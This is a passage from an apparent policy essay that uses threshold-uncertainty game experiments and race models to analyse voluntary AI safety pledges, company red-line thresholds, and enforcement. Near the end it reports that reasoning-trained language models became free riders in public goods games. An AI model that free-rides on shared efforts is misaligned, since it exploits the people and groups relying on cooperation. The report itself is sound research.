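Even a closer match between forecast and record would not prove that threshold uncertainty is the cause, because the researchers could already see part of what they were forecasting. Countries had submitted their 2020 pledges by 2010, and their first Paris pledges were public before Hurlstone and colleagues wrote their review.

Groups also break pledges when there is no threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game of gradual climate change, only a third of players gave as much as they had pledged. The mock conferences had no threshold either, yet countries committed to less than their common goal. Ordinary free riding could therefore produce the same record, as could voter opposition, indifference to future generations or disagreement over who should pay.

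There has also been progress that the one-shot experiments cannot explain. In its 2025 report, UNEP projects warming of just under 3 °C under current policies, down from just under 4 °C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. It credits the agreement with much of the drop. But solar power has spread much faster than forecasters expected, and nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the agreement. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, cheaper technology makes cooperation possible over a wider range of uncertainty, but it would also lead countries to cut emissions out of self-interest.

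If governments pledged more and kept more of their pledges after scientists located a danger more precisely, while costs and politics stayed much the same, that would be stronger evidence that threshold uncertainty was a cause of the earlier shortfall.

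## What the experiments suggest for uncertain AI risk thresholds

The climate experiments suggest an argument that voluntary pledges to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would fall short. Suppose that AI becomes catastrophic for every developer and country beyond some level of capability, but nobody knows where that level is. Any developer or country that holds back loses money and perhaps a lead over rivals, and promises to stop short of the dangerous level are voluntary. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were in a similar position when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Their groups gave far less than they pledged and failed every time.

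In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies the 2014 experiment to AI in this way, but claims more than the results support by writing that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. In the laboratory, only uncertainty about the location had this effect. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss avoided catastrophe. Nobody knows how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but that alone need not stop developers from cooperating.

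Mengesha attributes the collapse to players not knowing how others would respond, and proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. But Barrett and Dannenberg's players saw every pledge before deciding, and most still broke their own because keeping it cost money. A registry could help more in an emergency, when organizations mostly want to coordinate their responses. Mengesha also suggests bonds that organizations would forfeit if they failed to act. Like the deposits in Cherry and McEvoy's experiment, these would make breaking a promise more expensive.

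### Thresholds in nature and thresholds on paper

The argument concerns the point at which AI would actually become catastrophic, but AI companies also write thresholds into their safety policies. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), policy director at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes these thresholds as conditional red lines. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place. The forum post *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* quotes an example from Anthropic, whose threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

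Writing down a precise threshold does not create the same incentive to cooperate as discovering where the danger begins. In the laboratory, players who knew the threshold cooperated because falling short by a single chip would have brought the whole loss. A company that crosses its own threshold without protections loses nothing unless the real danger happens to begin there or someone else penalizes it, and it can also move the threshold. In terms of Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a written threshold therefore does not change the prisoners' dilemma.

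A risk threshold could still give developers a common target. In Brown and Kroll's experiment, groups gave more when the same gamble came with a fixed goal. But groups can choose the wrong target. In the 2025 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups that had received the precise warning aimed for the middle of the range instead of the safe total.

Developers may also not know whether they have crossed a written threshold, whereas the laboratory players could count their chips. The same forum post quotes OpenAI as treating a launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the models met its definition. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists how to measure such thresholds, and how to keep companies from gaming them, among the open questions.

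### How large the loss would have to be

A large enough catastrophe would make restraint worthwhile even under wide uncertainty. With the laboratory costs and a threshold range of 100 chips, full contribution becomes a Nash equilibrium when the loss reaches €95, compared with the €15 used in the experiment. The game would then be a coordination game, in which pledges can help.

The table shows how this figure changes if the game more closely resembles AI development. The first two rows follow directly from Barrett and Dannenberg's formula. The others extend the model in ways their experiments did not test.

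| Version of the game | Loss per player that makes full contribution a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Range of 100 chips | €95 |
| Range of 50 chips | €47.50 |
| Range of 100, and each chip kept earns an extra €1 at rivals' expense | €195 |
| Range of 100, but players see only a 10% chance that any threshold exists | €950 |
| Range of 100, with both the extra €1 and the 10% chance | €1,950 |
| Range of 100, but only the smallest contribution counts | €5 |

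Contributing everything cost each laboratory player €11, so a loss of €95 is almost nine times the cost of full restraint. An AI catastrophe that killed most people would surely exceed that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar point about two states racing to build superintelligence. If a state fears catastrophe enough, pausing becomes its best choice even if its rival continues. If they fear it less, both states may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. If each fears the rival's victory more than the catastrophe, they race even though both expect the race to end in catastrophe.

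The relevant loss in these calculations is the loss to whoever makes the decision. A company can lose its future profits, but its accounts do not include most of the harm to everyone else. If its managers personally care about that harm, the relevant loss is larger.

The gains from being first work in the opposite direction. A country that cuts emissions less than others saves money, but an AI developer that holds back less may also take customers, investment or military advantage from those that hold back more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines agreements enforced through AI chips, weighs the gains from winning against the chance of catastrophe. In one of its examples, breaking the agreement looks rational only to a state that puts its odds of winning at three to one or better. Detecting violations quickly makes those odds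 harder to reach.

Climate negotiators mostly agree that dangerous thresholds exist, but AI experts do not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several estimates of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 20%. In a 2023 survey, most researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10% if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, but 38% put it at 10% or more. A developer that sees a 1% chance needs a loss ten times as large to justify restraint as one that sees a 10% chance. These odds are also guesses, and laboratory groups probably contributed somewhat less when they did not know the odds.

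AI also differs from emissions in how individual efforts combine. Emission cuts add up, but the danger from AI may depend on the most advanced system anyone has built. Suppose the laboratory group's total counted as ten times its smallest contribution. If everyone else gave everything, a player who kept one expensive chip would also cancel one chip from each of the others. The chance of catastrophe would rise by ten percentage points, and the player would lose €2 on average to save €1. Giving everything would then be an equilibrium even with a loss of €5.

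That equilibrium would be fragile, because no player could make up for a reckless one. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of holding back, all ten would do so only about 35% of the time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) says AI developers include companies, universities, countries and open-source communities, and argues that coordination is structurally harder than it was for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Far fewer developers can build the most advanced systems, which makes coordination more manageable while that remains true.

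### Models of technology races

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk may grow as the leader moves further ahead.

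Suppose the firms are level and have just reached the limit. Keeping pace with safety research is better for both than racing if

yearly risk from racing > (1 − speed of safety research) × yearly profit growth from racing.

The speed of safety research is measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the yearly risk is the constant risk that would be as harmful to them as the changing risk they face. If profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at half the top speed, slowing to the pace of safety research lowers growth by five percentage points. Slowing down is then better for both firms if racing carries a risk above 5% a year.

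A firm might still race when pacing would be better for both firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is an equilibrium but pacing is not when the risk is low relative to profits. At intermediate risk, either is possible, and at high risk, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Both firms in the model know exactly where the danger begins, so locating the threshold would not be enough to prevent a race if the risk beyond it were small compared with the profits.

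Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When firms can't monitor each other perfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition.

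Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that openness can also make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states decide once how much safety to give up for speed. Safety runs from 0 to 1 and equals the winner's chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose that each state knows the other's capability and the better performer always wins. The leader then chooses

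safety = lead in capability / enmity, up to a maximum of 1,

where enmity is the share of the prize's value that a state loses if its rival wins safely. With a lead of 0.45 and enmity of 0.9, the leader accepts an even chance of disaster. If the states are level, neither invests in safety at all.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that know their rivals' capabilities relax when they are far apart and cut corners when they are close. The model finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy except when small leads decide the race. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably differs on transparency because its firms can respond to a rival that speeds up, while the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model cannot. Neither model includes uncertainty about where the danger begins, so neither tests Barrett and Dannenberg's prediction.

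*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes pledges in a model of two teams racing for a large prize. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, but the team that does it may lose everything. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if that risk is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. Yet unsafe work tends to spread by imitation unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between these levels, teams need something to hold them to safe work.

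In the model, two teams can agree to work safely, and a team that breaks the agreement loses speed as punishment. Teams that refuse to sign go unpunished, but they can't exploit the caution of signers that punish cheats, because those signers work unsafely when a rival refuses to sign. In the simulations, such agreements made safe work much more common where it was needed. When punishing a cheat hurt the punisher a lot relative to its effect on the cheat, some teams signed and then cheated.

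Nobody has to make these pledges, but they are binding once made. Their success therefore supports the laboratory evidence on penalties more than it supports relying on nonbinding promises. The model also leaves out the shared catastrophe, because in it an accident harms only the team that took the risk.

### People and language models in AI races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race online. They paired participants as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338. Each round, a company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won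 100 units, but a winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the treatment. The chance was proportionally smaller for winners who had chosen Unsafe less often.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, the clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

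The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (P = .048) and not significant in the other (P = .113).

If developers follow their rivals in the same way, one broken safety pledge could lead to others. But the players could not cause a catastrophe for each other, and the loser never faced the risk. The experiment therefore shows how people race when recklessness endangers only themselves, and it leaves out the main reason for AI developers to cooperate.

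In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most models also played much more uniformly than people did. Some models may not have followed the game properly. The researchers tested this separately on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

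Huynh and colleagues paired models with scripted partners in the 2008 threshold game. In some games the partners gave nothing, and in others they gave so much that the group was certain to succeed. Giving nothing was the best reply in both cases, but no model consistently gave nothing. Two of the five kept giving large amounts even after the outcome was settled.

The researchers also simulated users copying whichever models earned most. In a population of six agents, this favored the model that gave least. At a 90% chance of loss, groups reached the threshold 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In larger populations facing moderate or high risk, copying favored a model that gave exactly its fair share. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason became free riders in ordinary public goods games, so more capable models may not cooperate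 better.

These results matter for people who let AI agents manage shared budgets or computing power. They are weak evidence of how companies or states would restrain AI development, because company and state leaders answer to shareholders or voters, and because a small change in a prompt can alter what a model does.

### AI pledges in practice

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define its own thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Laboratory players who chose their own obligations often chose easy ones, and companies could likewise choose thresholds that barely limit what they develop or deploy.

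*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well companies had kept an earlier set of promises, made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each scored at least 60%. The promises were often vague and nobody had set up monitoring, so low scores may partly reflect secrecy. The promises covered things like security testing and labelling AI-generated content, which are a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a more capable model. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether companies would stop at a danger point.

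Some companies also make their restraint depend on what others do. Mengesha reports that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without similar safeguards. This policy resembles conditional cooperation and protects a careful company from being exploited, but one careless developer could weaken protections elsewhere.

Outside review could make such policies more credible. In Barrett and Dannenberg's review experiment, players could already see every contribution, and adding grades had little effect. Review of AI companies might have more effect because it could reveal work that rivals cannot see. But Mengesha points out that competition gives companies and states reasons to conceal what their systems can do, which makes their commitments harder to believe.

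Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Such statements resemble proposals in the laboratory games that set a goal for the group without settling what each player would give up. In the 2014 experiment, most players facing a threshold range of 140 to 160 chips proposed the safe total, but no group reached it.

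An agreement with disclosure and independent checks could show each party whether the others were holding back. The experiments suggest this would help most if every party already wanted to hold back as long as the others did. If each still gained by racing, the agreement would also need penalties.

### Measurement or enforcement

One response is for researchers to reduce the uncertainty, which would not require locating the danger point exactly. The precision needed depends on the size of the loss, so if developers agreed that an AI catastrophe would be very bad for them, even rough measurements might be enough.

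Such measurements may be hard to obtain. Tests show what a model can do under certain conditions, but they don't show where catastrophe begins. Mengesha cites Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who found that even sophisticated tests of AI's hacking abilities fail to capture real-world risk. Climate scientists can study ancient ice sheets that collapsed, but AI has no comparable record. Early warnings helped some laboratory groups when the warnings were precise and came halfway through the game, but the first clear warning about AI could be a serious accident.

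Enforcement does not require knowing where the danger begins, because a large enough fine that nobody can avoid makes full contribution an equilibrium even when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range. But someone would have to set limits for AI developers, detect hidden work and penalize powerful companies or states. Limits set without knowing the threshold could also be too strict. Han and colleagues find that when the risk is low, punishing all risk-taking loses the benefits of faster development, and Fudenberg and Koh note critics' concern that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

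If AI capabilities advance faster than researchers can narrow the range of possible danger points, developers will have to decide whether to hold back while the incentives still favor racing. Inspectors could probably measure what developers are building sooner than scientists could locate the danger point. Publishing the inspectors' findings without an agreement could intensify a race between close rivals, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. If an agreement let others respond quickly to a breach, the same findings would make it harder to gain by cheating.
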